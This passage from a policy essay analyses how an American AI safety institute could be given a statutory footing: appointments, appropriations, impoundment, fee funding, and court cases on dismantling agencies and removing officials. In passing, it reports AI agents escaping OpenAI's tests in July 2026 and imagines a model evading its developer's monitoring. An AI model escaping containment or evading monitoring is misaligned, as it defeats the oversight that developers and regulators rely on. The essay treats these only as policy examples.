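The bill's strongest protection is against outright abolition. Lutnick could have closed the institute with an announcement in 2025, whereas under the bill he would have needed Congress. He did not try to close it, and the bill offers little protection against most of what has happened to the institute.

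### A confirmed head with power over developers

Congress could create a stronger body by putting the evaluators under an official who can act on their findings. The president would nominate this official for a fixed term, subject to Senate confirmation. The official would have a duty to publish and could order a developer to correct a dangerous model or keep it off the market.

Some bills already contain parts of this design. S. 5616, a Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress, proposed a separate AI Safety Review Office and oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only by its developer. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary first, but would also appoint that Under Secretary. According to the LessWrong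 essay, the department's other under secretaries all need Senate confirmation.

The essay attributes this to a quirk of naming, because the earlier draft gave similar duties to a director appointed by the Secretary. The Constitution allows Congress to let a department head appoint subordinate officers, but an official who writes binding rules for the whole AI industry is more like a Senate-confirmed under secretary than like the head of a small testing centre.

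Senate confirmation would have changed the events of 2026 somewhat. A nominee would have had to answer questions in public, and senators could have asked for a promise to keep publishing evaluations. After a dismissal, the law on federal vacancies would generally have limited an acting head to 210 days, with extensions while a nomination was pending. No such limit applies to the institute's leadership now. But confirmed posts can stay empty for a long time while the Senate is busy or divided. A team that has to test new models every few months may do better with a good director appointed in a week.

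Corrective powers would matter more to safety than how appointments are made. When agents escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026, the present institute could have offered advice, but a body with corrective powers could have ordered the company to stop similar tests until it had fixed the containment.

These powers might also put the institute under more pressure over its decisions. Developers that now accept a tester without powers would have much more reason to lobby against a regulator or try to influence who runs it, and a president would have more reason to control it. But the powers might make the institute harder to close, since British regulators have tended to outlive bodies that represent consumers or other groups.

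Obernolte's two bills awkwardly separate testing from power over companies. The center in the AI Security and Innovation Act would have testers but no power over companies. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Under Secretary, but its July text provides no testing team and no link to the center.

If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the center's confidentiality clause could also hinder the regulator. Suppose a developer shares details of its safeguards during a voluntary test, and the center's staff learn from them that the model can evade the developer's monitoring. The clause would bar any federal body from using that information to regulate the activity concerned. The Under Secretary might then have to wait for an audit or an incident report before acting on a danger already known to others in the same department.

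The clause has a good reason behind it, since companies may not volunteer models if what they disclose can be used against them. Congress could keep it for ordinary findings and make an exception for those that show an imminent risk of serious harm. The exception would discourage some cooperation, but it is hard to defend barring a regulator from using the government's best evidence in an emergency.

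### South Korea: permission to run an institute

South Korea has already put its AI safety institute into law, a step Congress is still discussing. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

Article 12 of the Act provides that the Minister of Science and ICT "may" operate an AI safety research institute. It lists the institute's work, including analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with foreign counterparts, and allows the government to fund it. The institute therefore has a clear legal mandate, and the ministry can show that the legislature approved the work it is paying for.

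But the article permits the minister to run an institute without requiring it, so a minister could close the institute without breaching the article. South Korea's institute is statutory in the sense that a law describes and authorizes it, but its existence still depends on a ministerial decision, as in Britain and Canada. Obernolte's bill would bind the American Secretary more firmly, because it uses "shall", but only for five years, while the Korean minister's permission has no end date.

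## Money: how budgets control a body whatever its legal basis

South Korea's act allows the government to fund its AI safety institute without specifying an amount. The American bills do specify amounts, but they don't provide the money. In both countries, the number of people the institute can hire depends on a separate budget decision. In the United States, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees largely make that decision, and they don't have to follow the committees that write AI bills.

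Disagreement among the House, the Senate and the president protects a statutory body from abolition, because the law that created it stays in force unless they agree to repeal it. But it also threatens the body's funding every year, since the money stops if they cannot agree on an appropriation.

### From authorization to spending

An authorization only permits spending, and Congress can fund a programme without one. A House rule lets members object to unauthorized spending, but the House usually waives the rule. The authorization for NIST's AI work under section 22A expired after fiscal 2025, but Congress still told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ.

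The money comes through twelve annual appropriations bills. The president sends a request, committees in both houses write their own versions, and both houses must pass the same text before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. They rarely finish in time, so they pass a continuing resolution, which usually keeps agencies at their existing funding for a few weeks or months. Without one, most of an agency's staff have to stop work, even if the agency was created by statute.

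After the president signs an appropriations act, the White House budget office releases the money in portions and reviews agencies' plans for it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from late March, showed that NIST's spending plan for fiscal 2026 was still under executive review almost halfway through that fiscal year. NIST was also preparing its request for fiscal 2028. An institute that discovers in spring that it needs twice as many biologists may wait well over a year for the money.

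Congress can keep a body from functioning by appropriating little or no money for it, and it can also attach conditions to the money it provides. How binding those conditions are depends on where Congress puts them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, would reserve "not less than $16,400,000" of the trade agency's money for enforcing trade rules against China. The agency would have to comply if Congress enacted that wording.

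Congress put the institute's $10 million in the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 act. A section of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a joint statement by negotiators from both houses. Such joint statements do not bind agencies as law, so the section does not make the $10 million allocation legally binding.

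The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service, a federal agency, had used a lump-sum appropriation to fund a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress knew about the programme but had never set money aside for it in a statute. When the agency closed it and moved the staff to other work, families sued. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts could not review the decision, because a lump-sum appropriation leaves the agency free to choose among permissible uses. An agency does not break the law by ignoring a committee's wishes about how to spend such money, though it risks trouble at its next budget hearing.

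Most agencies prefer to avoid that trouble, so report language still matters. The Commerce Department's yearly funding act has long required 15 days' notice to the appropriations committees before an agency shifts money to end a programme, reorganize an office or even rename one. This requirement covers much smaller changes than the one in NIST's own statute. In April 2026, NIST sent such a notice about a reorganization.

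A dollar figure also makes it easier to notice when an agency moves money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with its own figure, even one that appears only in a report, as a separate item in the agency's spending plan, and the agency must explain any proposal to move that money. The statement covers other departments, but it shows why supporters of a small office fight for a sentence in a report.

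### When the executive does not spend

Impoundment is when the executive withholds money Congress has appropriated. Congress restricted it in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programmes he disliked. A president who wants to cancel funding must now propose a rescission to Congress and may withhold the money for 45 days of session. If Congress has not agreed by then, the president must release it.

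This timetable leaves a gap late in the fiscal year, when money can expire before the 45 days are over. In August 2025 President Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire within that period. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. It did not finally decide whether this was lawful, but by then there was little chance that the money would be spent.

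NIST's research account is safer from this method because its money stays available until NIST spends it, so a president cannot wait for it to expire. But a delay is also harder to prove, since no deadline passes and officials can always say they intend to spend the money later.

Delay seems common enough to worry members of Congress. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend what Congress gave them. The group campaigns for research funding, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Senate's draft bills contain new or stronger reporting rules. Many of these rules concern the National Science Foundation, which has had its own founding statute since 1950.

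A Secretary who wanted to shrink the institute would hardly need to impound its funds. The Secretary could leave its vacancies open and spend the money elsewhere in NIST's laboratories. NIST would still have spent its whole research appropriation, so Congress's auditors would find no impoundment. If the text of the appropriations act specified a sum for the institute, the Secretary would have to withhold the money openly.

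### The American institute's money, year by year

The institute's money comes from NIST's research account. The institute has no line of its own in the appropriations acts, but the explanatory statement includes a figure for it.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Committee proposals | Outcome for the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Written before the institute existed | Mostly written before the institute existed | Up to $10 million |
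| 2025 | About $48 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | House: NIST $45 million below 2024 | Most accounts, and in effect the institute, stayed at the 2024 level |
| 2026 | NIST cut by $325 million | House: $1.28 billion for NIST; Senate: $1.605 billion | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $17 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | House: up to $15 million for the institute; Senate: $1.1 billion for NIST | Undecided in early December 2026 |

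The Biden administration created the institute a month into fiscal 2024, and Congress provided the first $10 million the following March. Congress then failed to agree on regular appropriations bills for 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, a full-year continuing resolution kept most CJS accounts at their 2024 level. The institute did not get the much larger sum that Biden had requested, although Congress never voted on the institute itself.

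For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, partly arguing that NIST had funded a "radical climate agenda". MeriTalk reported that a Republican-led House panel instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, and Congress eventually gave NIST $1.85 billion. The institute housed at NIST had become less important by then, but the push to cut NIST's budget came from the administration rather than Congress.

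That total makes NIST look better funded than it is. Its research account rose by $392 million from its 2025 level, but budget slides from NIST (2026) show that $405 million of the new total went to earmarks, which are projects chosen by members of Congress, many of them outside the agency. Money for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million. The earmarks came to about forty times the maximum that Congress allowed for the institute.

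The words "up to" make $10 million the institute's maximum and set no minimum, whereas the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work is a minimum. NIST could give the institute $4 million, spend the rest on other AI work, and follow both instructions. The $10 million a year that news reports say the institute receives is therefore the most Congress intended it to have.

For 2027, the administration asked for $17 million more for AI at NIST, including an expansion of the institute, while proposing to cut the laboratories as a whole by about 14%. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) accepted a cut of almost the same size and raised the institute's maximum to $15 million. But it told NIST to use part of that money for a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The programme may be worthwhile, since smugglers move restricted chips across borders, but it is not model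 testing, and it could use up the whole increase. By contrast, the committee asked NIST to spend at least as much on quantum research as in 2026.

The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate's version came out in November. A summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions AI among the purposes of NIST's $1.1 billion but gives no figure for the institute.

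It may be a while before either version matters. The current continuing resolution expires on 11 December 2026, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, as expecting another that lasts until February or March. A new resolution would keep the institute's funding at its 2026 level unless Congress wrote in an exception. The White House has asked for several exceptions, including money for missile defence and fighting wildfires. If Congress passes nothing by the December deadline, the institute's evaluators will probably have to stop work.

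### What $20 million or $100 million would mean

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act includes $20 million a year, and his draft of the Great American AI Act includes $100 million. He considers the larger sum closer to what the work needs. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science director also told lawmakers the institute would benefit from more resources.

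Suppose a specialist costs the institute $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and office costs. The whole $10 million would then pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing, security or outside experts. With $20 million the institute could run a modest evaluation team, but probably not one that covered cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and foreign models at once.

But an appropriations subcommittee works within a fixed total, and the one that funds NIST also funds the FBI, NASA, the census and weather forecasting. If it gave the institute $100 million without adding to NIST's budget, the institute would take about 14% of what the House bill provides for NIST's laboratories. The laboratories' managers and the members of Congress who represent their districts would notice the loss.

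An authorization helps by giving the institute's supporters an official funding figure to cite and by committing a majority, at least on paper, to the work. But the bill's supporters would then have to persuade appropriators to fund the institute every year. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for the institute in June did not require its members to find the money.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

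Congress can close a statutory body of technical experts without repealing the law that created it, as it did when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 had set up the office to advise members of Congress on science and technology. Its board had twelve members of Congress, six from each party and six from each house. The office produced about 750 reports and other studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

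By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 full-time staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. Republicans had just won both houses and promised to cut the cost of Congress, and the office was a convenient target. Critics complained that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and that other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives still resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

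The office had defenders in both parties. In June 1995, the House voted 228 to 201 for an amendment by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, to keep a smaller version running with money from the Library of Congress. The Senate rejected a similar attempt in July by 54 votes to 45. In the final bill, House and Senate negotiators included money only for an orderly shutdown, and the office closed at the end of September.

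The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 is still in the U.S. Code. It provides for a board, a director and an advisory council, all of which have been vacant for three decades. Supporters have tried several times to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. The House included $6 million for it in a bill for fiscal 2020, but the Senate did not agree. As in 1995, the support of one house was not enough. Opponents would have needed both houses and a president to repeal the act, but they needed only one house to block the office's funding.

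Obernolte's bill would give the AI institute the same kind of protection that the Office of Technology Assessment had, but for only five years. The comparison is imperfect because the office served Congress and was not part of a department. The institute has no budget line of its own, which makes it vulnerable to a hostile Secretary but somewhat harder for a budget-cutting Congress to target. Members looking for savings in 1995 could find the office's $22 million on a short list of legislative accounts. Members today would have to read deep into a statement on NIST to find the institute.

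The old act still allowed Congress to reopen the office with a single appropriation and no new founding law. If a future Congress stopped funding a statutory AI institute, the next one could restart it the same way, though the institute would have to rebuild its staff from scratch.

### London and Brussels

The British institute's money depends much less on a yearly fight in the legislature. The government controls the Commons, which has not refused a department's request for money since 1919. The Treasury and the department make the real decision earlier, when they agree on a budget that usually covers several years.

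The British institute has put its funding at £66 million a year, about eight times the American figure by ABC News's count. In statements collected in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, an American software trade association claims that Britain has ten times the money and staff. The British institute has no more legal right to its budget than the American one does, and a prime minister who lost interest could cut it within the department without a separate vote in the Commons.

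The European Commission started the AI Office with about €46.5 million, largely moved from existing programmes, and said in May 2024 that the office would have more than 140 staff. These figures are hard to compare with the British ones because the office's staff also write guidance, handle legal cases and promote the AI industry. Although the office is a statutory enforcer, it had 36 people evaluating models when enforcement began, while the British institute has more than a hundred technical experts.

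The European Parliament and the Council adopt the EU's budget each year within a seven-year framework. They set the number of permanent posts for the Commission as a whole, and the Commission decides how many the AI Office gets. The AI Act requires that the office have adequate resources but does not specify an amount, and a court would be reluctant to set one. The Digital Europe Programme, which pays the office's operating costs, ends with the current framework in 2027. The office's duties under the Act continue after that, so the Commission will need to find the money in whatever replaces the programme.

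### Money outside the yearly vote

A legislature can protect a body from these yearly decisions by funding it for several years at once. In the Senate's draft for 2027, for instance, $102 million of the trade agency's $590 million would stay available until September 2028. An AI institute with the same arrangement could sign a two-year computing contract or promise a specialist more than a few months' work. It would also still have some money if Congress missed a budget deadline, as it now does most years.

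Congress can take back money it has promised in advance. In 1967 it founded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a non-profit, by statute. It used to fund the corporation two years ahead, largely to keep politicians from punishing broadcasters for their programmes. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already provided. The following January, the corporation's board voted to dissolve it. Rescission bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so advance funding can be easier to cancel than a statute is to repeal.

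Fees on industry offer more independence. American agencies must normally hand money they receive to the Treasury, so an agency needs permission from Congress to keep a fee. The Patent and Trademark Office has that permission, and the House bill would make about $5.2 billion available to it for 2027, all from fees that inventors and companies pay. Congress still sets the amount each year, and in the past it sometimes used part of the fees for other purposes.

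The present institute could not easily fund itself through fees. NIST charges customers to calibrate their instruments, and in principle it could charge developers for evaluations too. But developers volunteer their models, and a bill for several million dollars would give them a good reason to stop. Fees work when the payer has no choice, so a law must first impose a duty, such as registering or submitting to an audit. This is why the Great American AI Act draft could propose fees on auditors and the largest developers, while the AI Security and Innovation Act, which creates no such duties, relies on appropriations.

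New York appears to have chosen fees to fund the office that its RAISE Act creates inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and the amended act would similarly charge each large AI developer a share of the office's costs. The office should therefore be able to grow with its workload without competing with schools and roads for state money.

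However, only a handful of companies would pay. A bank regulator can displease one bank with little effect on its income. If five developers each paid a fifth of an AI office's budget, a merger or one company's exit from the market could remove 20% of it. The others would have to make up the difference and would expect to be consulted on how the office spends the money.

The Food and Drug Administration's experience suggests that it is reasonable to worry about an agency deferring to the companies that fund it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that support the review of new medicines. The programme needs renewal every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with industry before each renewal. Reviews have become faster, which helps patients as well as companies, but critics argue that the agency has learned to treat the companies as customers. An AI evaluator funded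 by developers might similarly promise to finish every test within two weeks because they asked it to.

Another objection to any money outside the yearly vote is that it weakens democratic control. Voters elect legislators to decide how the government spends, and officials with guaranteed money have less reason to answer questions. Members of Congress who asked the institute in August why it had stopped publishing could threaten to withhold next year's money, which is one of the few threats they have. A guaranteed income would have made them easier for the institute's managers to ignore. A safety body can make mistakes, and a legislature should be able to stop paying for it.

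Lenders raised this objection in court against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that Congress founded in 2010. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by law, and needs no annual appropriation. The lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, but in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two because Congress had identified the money's source and purpose by statute.

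Congress could still cut the bureau's funding, even though the funding method was designed to protect the bureau from Congress. In July 2025 Congress lowered the bureau's maximum from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The method also did not stop a director from declining the money. Earlier that year the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had appointed, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment because it already had enough money.

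The better funding arrangements for an AI safety body keep some legislative control but remove the yearly risk of a sudden loss of funding. A law could set the fee by a formula, so that the body never has to bargain with the companies it tests, and let unspent money carry over. Congress could still vote each year on a spending ceiling, as it does for the patent office. It could also keep paying for basic research from general taxation, so that the institute could keep studying models whose developers pay no fee, including Chinese models that anyone can download.

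## What the executive can do to a body that has a statute

In 2025, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) turned down money for the bureau and tried to lay off most of its staff. He had no power to abolish it because Congress had created it by statute. The Trump administration set out to close or shrink three other statutory bodies that year: the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the Department of Education, and the US Institute of Peace.

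| Body | Protection in law | What the administration did | What courts did | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | 1998 act recognizing it as an agency; duty to consult Congress before reorganizing it | Cancelled most programmes and dismissed nearly all staff | One judge declined to intervene; an appeals court suspended another judge's order | The State Department took over the remaining programmes in July 2025 |
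| Department of Education | 1979 act founding it | Cut nearly half of its staff | A district judge ordered staff back; the Supreme Court lifted the order in July 2025 | Agreements of November 2025 let other departments run many of its programmes |
| US Institute of Peace | 1984 act, with limits on removing board members | Fired most of the board, then nearly all staff | A district judge ruled the takeover void in May 2025; an appeals court suspended the ruling in June | The State Department added Trump's name to the institute in December 2025 |
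| CFPB | 2010 act founding it | Tried to lay off most staff | A district judge barred its dismantling in March 2025 | The order is still in force, and the dispute over layoffs is on hold |

None of these statutes stopped the administration from starting, and only the CFPB's staff got court protection that lasted.

### Taking a statutory body apart

USAID is the closest parallel to an AI institute that Congress might codify. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961, and Congress wrote it into law in 1998 with an act that provides that the agency exists but does not fix its size. In early 2025 officials froze its payments, put most of its staff on leave and cancelled more than 80% of its programmes. A judge in Maryland ruled that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. A later victory in court could not have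 reopened clinics or brought back staff who had found other work.

At the Institute of Peace, the administration needed only to control the board. The law let a president remove a board member for reasons such as a serious crime or neglect of duty, or with the support of the board or of congressional committees. Trump fired most of the members without meeting these conditions. The three remaining members, who held their seats because of their government jobs, replaced the institute's president, and the new leadership dismissed nearly everyone else.

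A president can also leave a post without a confirmed holder. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has run the CFPB as acting head since February 2025. In November 2025 Trump nominated one of Vought's aides, which extended the legal limit on Vought's time as acting head. Trump named Brian Johnson, a former deputy director of the bureau, for the post only in June 2026 (Sweet 2026, *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*).

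Education Secretary Linda McMahon cut her department's staff even though she acknowledged that only Congress could close it. The government defended the layoffs in court as an efficiency measure. The department then signed agreements under which the Labor Department and others run its programmes while it keeps formal responsibility for them. This gets around the rule that a president may not move statutory duties to another department. A Commerce Secretary could do the same with a statutory AI centre, leaving it legally responsible for testing models while paying another agency's staff to do the work.

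### A shutdown made of small decisions

The Nixon administration openly planned to terminate the Office of Economic Opportunity, so a court had a definite plan to strike down. Officials today are more careful about what they put in writing, and much of the CFPB case has been about whether there was a shutdown plan to challenge.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold*, leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in February 2025 to lay off most of its roughly 1,700 employees. A union and other plaintiffs sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction the next month to stop the dismantling.

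On 15 August 2025 two of three appeals judges threw out the injunction. Courts can generally review only an agency's final actions, such as a rule or a completed decision, and the two judges thought the union had wrongly combined several separate decisions into a single shutdown plan (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They also held that claims over lost jobs had to go through the civil service's own review system (Mealey's, *En Banc Rehearing Granted After Split D.C. Circuit Rules*, 2026). On this view, an employee could contest a layoff and a contractor could contest a cancelled contract, but anyone would find it very hard to contest the closing of the agency.

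The ruling reflects a real concern that judges who could review an agency's staffing, contracts and office leases all at once would end up managing it. The Justice Department goes further and claims that courts have no authority over how the executive runs an agency, according to American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case*. The union answered that the ruling would let agencies evade review. That seems right, since an official who closed an agency gradually, without announcing it, would be harder to challenge in court than one who announced it.

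The full appeals court vacated the August decision in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025). In March 2026 the bureau adopted a smaller layoff plan. It told the court that this plan superseded all earlier ones (CFPB, 2026). In June the full court refused to let the bureau carry out the plan immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026), and sent it to Jackson to consider.

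Both sides then asked Jackson to wait. Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026) reports that the pause lasts until 60 days after the Senate confirms Johnson or 3 January 2027, whichever comes first. A Senate committee approved Johnson's nomination by 13 votes to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The administration says it will let Johnson consider whether to pursue the layoffs.

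The lawsuit has therefore kept the bureau open for well over a year and a half, though not working as before. Its staff fell to 1,174 even with the injunction in force. Sweet describes it as largely inoperable since Trump's return and says much of its recent activity has aimed to undo its earlier work. An AI institute with thirty evaluators would be in a worse position, because losing ten of them during the litigation could leave it unable to test models.

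### The legal minimum

The CFPB's March 2026 plan is an unusually detailed example of an agency working out how little its statute requires. In *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, Gradler (2026), the bureau's deputy director, recommended how many people each division should keep. The Office of Minority and Women Inclusion, for instance, had 14 staff. Congress requires the office to exist, and its main remaining duty is an annual report. Gradler judged that one employee could do the work and recommended keeping two.

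| Part of the bureau | What the statute requires | Staff in early 2026 | Staff under the plan | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer response and education | A toll-free number, website and complaints database; reports to Congress | 127 | 90 | 29% |
| Enforcement | The bureau "shall" enforce consumer finance law and "may" take any authorized action | 137 | 50 | 64% |
| Supervision | Examinations of financial companies "on a periodic basis" | 350 | 77 | 78% |
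| Minority and women inclusion | An office; an annual report | 14 | 2 | 86% |
| Whole bureau | | 1,174 | 556 | 53% |

The complaints service, which Congress described in detail, would keep most of its staff. Supervision would lose nearly four fifths of its staff, although the statute also requires the bureau to examine companies. The statute's wording is only part of the reason for this difference, since the bureau's leaders say they favour consumer education. But the wording matters because it is much easier to prove in court that nobody is answering a telephone line than that an agency is examining too few banks.

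A statute that says an agency "may" act gives it permission, so a court cannot normally order it to act. The word "shall" usually creates a duty, but courts cannot enforce every duty. In the leading case, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), Congress had told the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain land in Utah suitable for protection as wilderness, and conservationists sued the agency for doing too little about off-road vehicles there. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that courts can make an agency take a specific action that the law requires but cannot supervise how well it pursues a broad goal.

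Whether a court can enforce an AI institute's duties depends on how they are worded. NIST "may" set up testbeds under section 22A of its founding act, so a court could not order it to build one. The director "shall" test American models under Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, so a court might act if the director tested none, but it would probably not decide whether a few quick tests were enough. Where there is a 90-day deadline for publishing summaries, a judge could see that the deadline had passed and order publication.

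Courts find duties to enforce the law especially hard to turn into orders, because officials have to choose which cases to bring. To support the cuts, Gradler quotes Jackson's own opinion, in which she accepted that the president's policy aims bear heavily on "how vigorously" the bureau enforces particular provisions. An AI regulator with a duty to enforce safety rules could similarly bring very few cases and say that it had other priorities.

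### The National AI Initiative Office

Congress has already used mandatory language for an AI office, though that office does not test models. Under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the head of the White House science office "shall establish or designate" a National AI Initiative Office, appoint its director and give it sufficient staff. The office supports the committees that coordinate federal AI research, acts as a contact point for outsiders and informs the public.

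At first the White House did what Congress asked. Trump's first administration opened the office in January 2021, less than two weeks after the act became law, with Lynne Parker as its director. Parker stayed under Biden until 2022, and the office opened a public website. The office and its mission survived the change of party, partly because both administrations wanted federal agencies to do more with AI.

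The National AI Initiative Office is much less visible in Trump's second term. In February 2025, the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan through a different office, which coordinates federal research on networking and information technology. The plan came out that July under the names of the president's science adviser, AI adviser and national security adviser. It is unclear from the public record how many people now work in the Initiative Office, or whether it has a full-time director.

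Even if the office has almost nobody left, a breach of the act would be hard to prove. The White House could say it had "designated" existing staff to do the work, and Congress never specified how many people would be enough. The statute keeps the office available to a future president, but it cannot make the current president rely on it for AI policy.

### Who could sue, and for what

A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The plaintiffs in the CFPB case could point to lost jobs and lost help, since they included its employees' union, organizations that relied on its services, and a pastor who had sought its help with student loans.

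It is harder to think of plaintiffs for an AI testing body. Its staff could sue over dismissals, but a court might send them to the civil service boards, as the August 2025 panel did with the bureau's employees. A developer that disliked being tested would have no reason to sue if the tests stopped. Ordinary people might be less safe, but courts usually reject suits based on a worry that everyone shares. Individual members of Congress generally cannot sue just because an official ignores a law they voted for. American Banker notes that 36 members supported the CFPB plaintiffs in a brief. The case still depended on the plaintiffs' own injuries.

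A duty to publish would largely solve this problem. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters could sue over financial information they believed the law required a lobbying group to disclose, because lacking that information was itself an injury. If Congress required an AI body to publish its evaluations, a researcher or company that needed a withheld report could make a similar claim, though a court might ask how they would have used it. The House bill does not create this duty.

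A statute also helps Congress outside court. If a statute had set a reporting deadline, the members who asked in August about the American institute's silence could have asked which official missed the deadline and who gave the instruction. Even if a committee chose not to ask, any member, journalist or later committee could still find that the deadline had been missed.

### Firing the head of an independent agency

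For ninety years Congress could make some agencies partly independent by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had five commissioners with seven-year terms. A president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without citing any of these reasons, and one of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

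On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the limits on removing Federal Trade Commission members. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. The Court said the commission uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues in federal court.

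The dissenting justices argued that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice. The majority answered the argument for independence by saying that officials insulated from the president often become more dependent on Congress. This is partly true, because an agency head still needs money and goodwill from congressional committees. But a president can fire an official quickly, while Congress can exert pressure only through many members who disagree with one another.

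The FTC survives the ruling. The Court's practice is to strike out the limit on removal and leave the rest of an agency's statute in force, so the ruling makes an agency less independent but does not affect its legal existence.

The Federal Reserve has an exception because it resembles the early national banks, but an AI body has no such history to rely on. Ballotpedia reports that in a 5–4 decision the same day, the Court kept Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit over Trump's attempt to fire her continues.

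### What is left for an independent AI body

An official who could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model would be using executive power. After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly cannot stop a president from firing that official. A fixed term would make an early dismissal conspicuous but would not prevent it. The president would therefore probably be able to control any AI regulator with power over developers through dismissals.

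A body that only tests models and reports has a better argument. The Court accepted that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, and it contrasted lawsuits with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But it described those powers as helping Congress legislate, and an institute inside the Commerce Department that negotiates with developers and advises the president does not obviously fit that description.

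The Institute of Peace regulates nobody, and the district judge concluded that it was outside the executive branch. But the appeals judges who suspended her ruling in 2025 thought the institute probably exercised executive power, because its work abroad affects foreign policy. An AI institute that examines Chinese models and tests others jointly with Britain could face the same argument.

The director of a small AI centre might keep some protection from removal if the Secretary of Commerce made the appointment. Older decisions let Congress limit the removal of certain junior officers whom a department head appoints, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling did not address them directly. But the president could still fire a Secretary who refused to remove the director, and any Secretary could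 cut the centre's staff.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can still shape agencies through procedure, for example by requiring Senate confirmation or a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a commission to act. But a quorum rule could let a president stop an AI commission's evaluations by leaving seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, already had a quorum rule when Trump fired one of its members in January 2025. The board then had too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

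Procedural protections also need a remedy for violations. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing either. A judge found the firings unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give notice and fire them again. A duty to publish evaluations would be more durable, since it would bind whoever held the post after a dismissal.

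Congress could go further and put an evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot remove the Comptroller General, who runs that office for a 15-year term. An evaluator with similar protection could test models with developers' consent and publish the results without White House approval. It could not order a developer to change anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress could also close the evaluator, as it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

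## The arguments for and against a statutory footing

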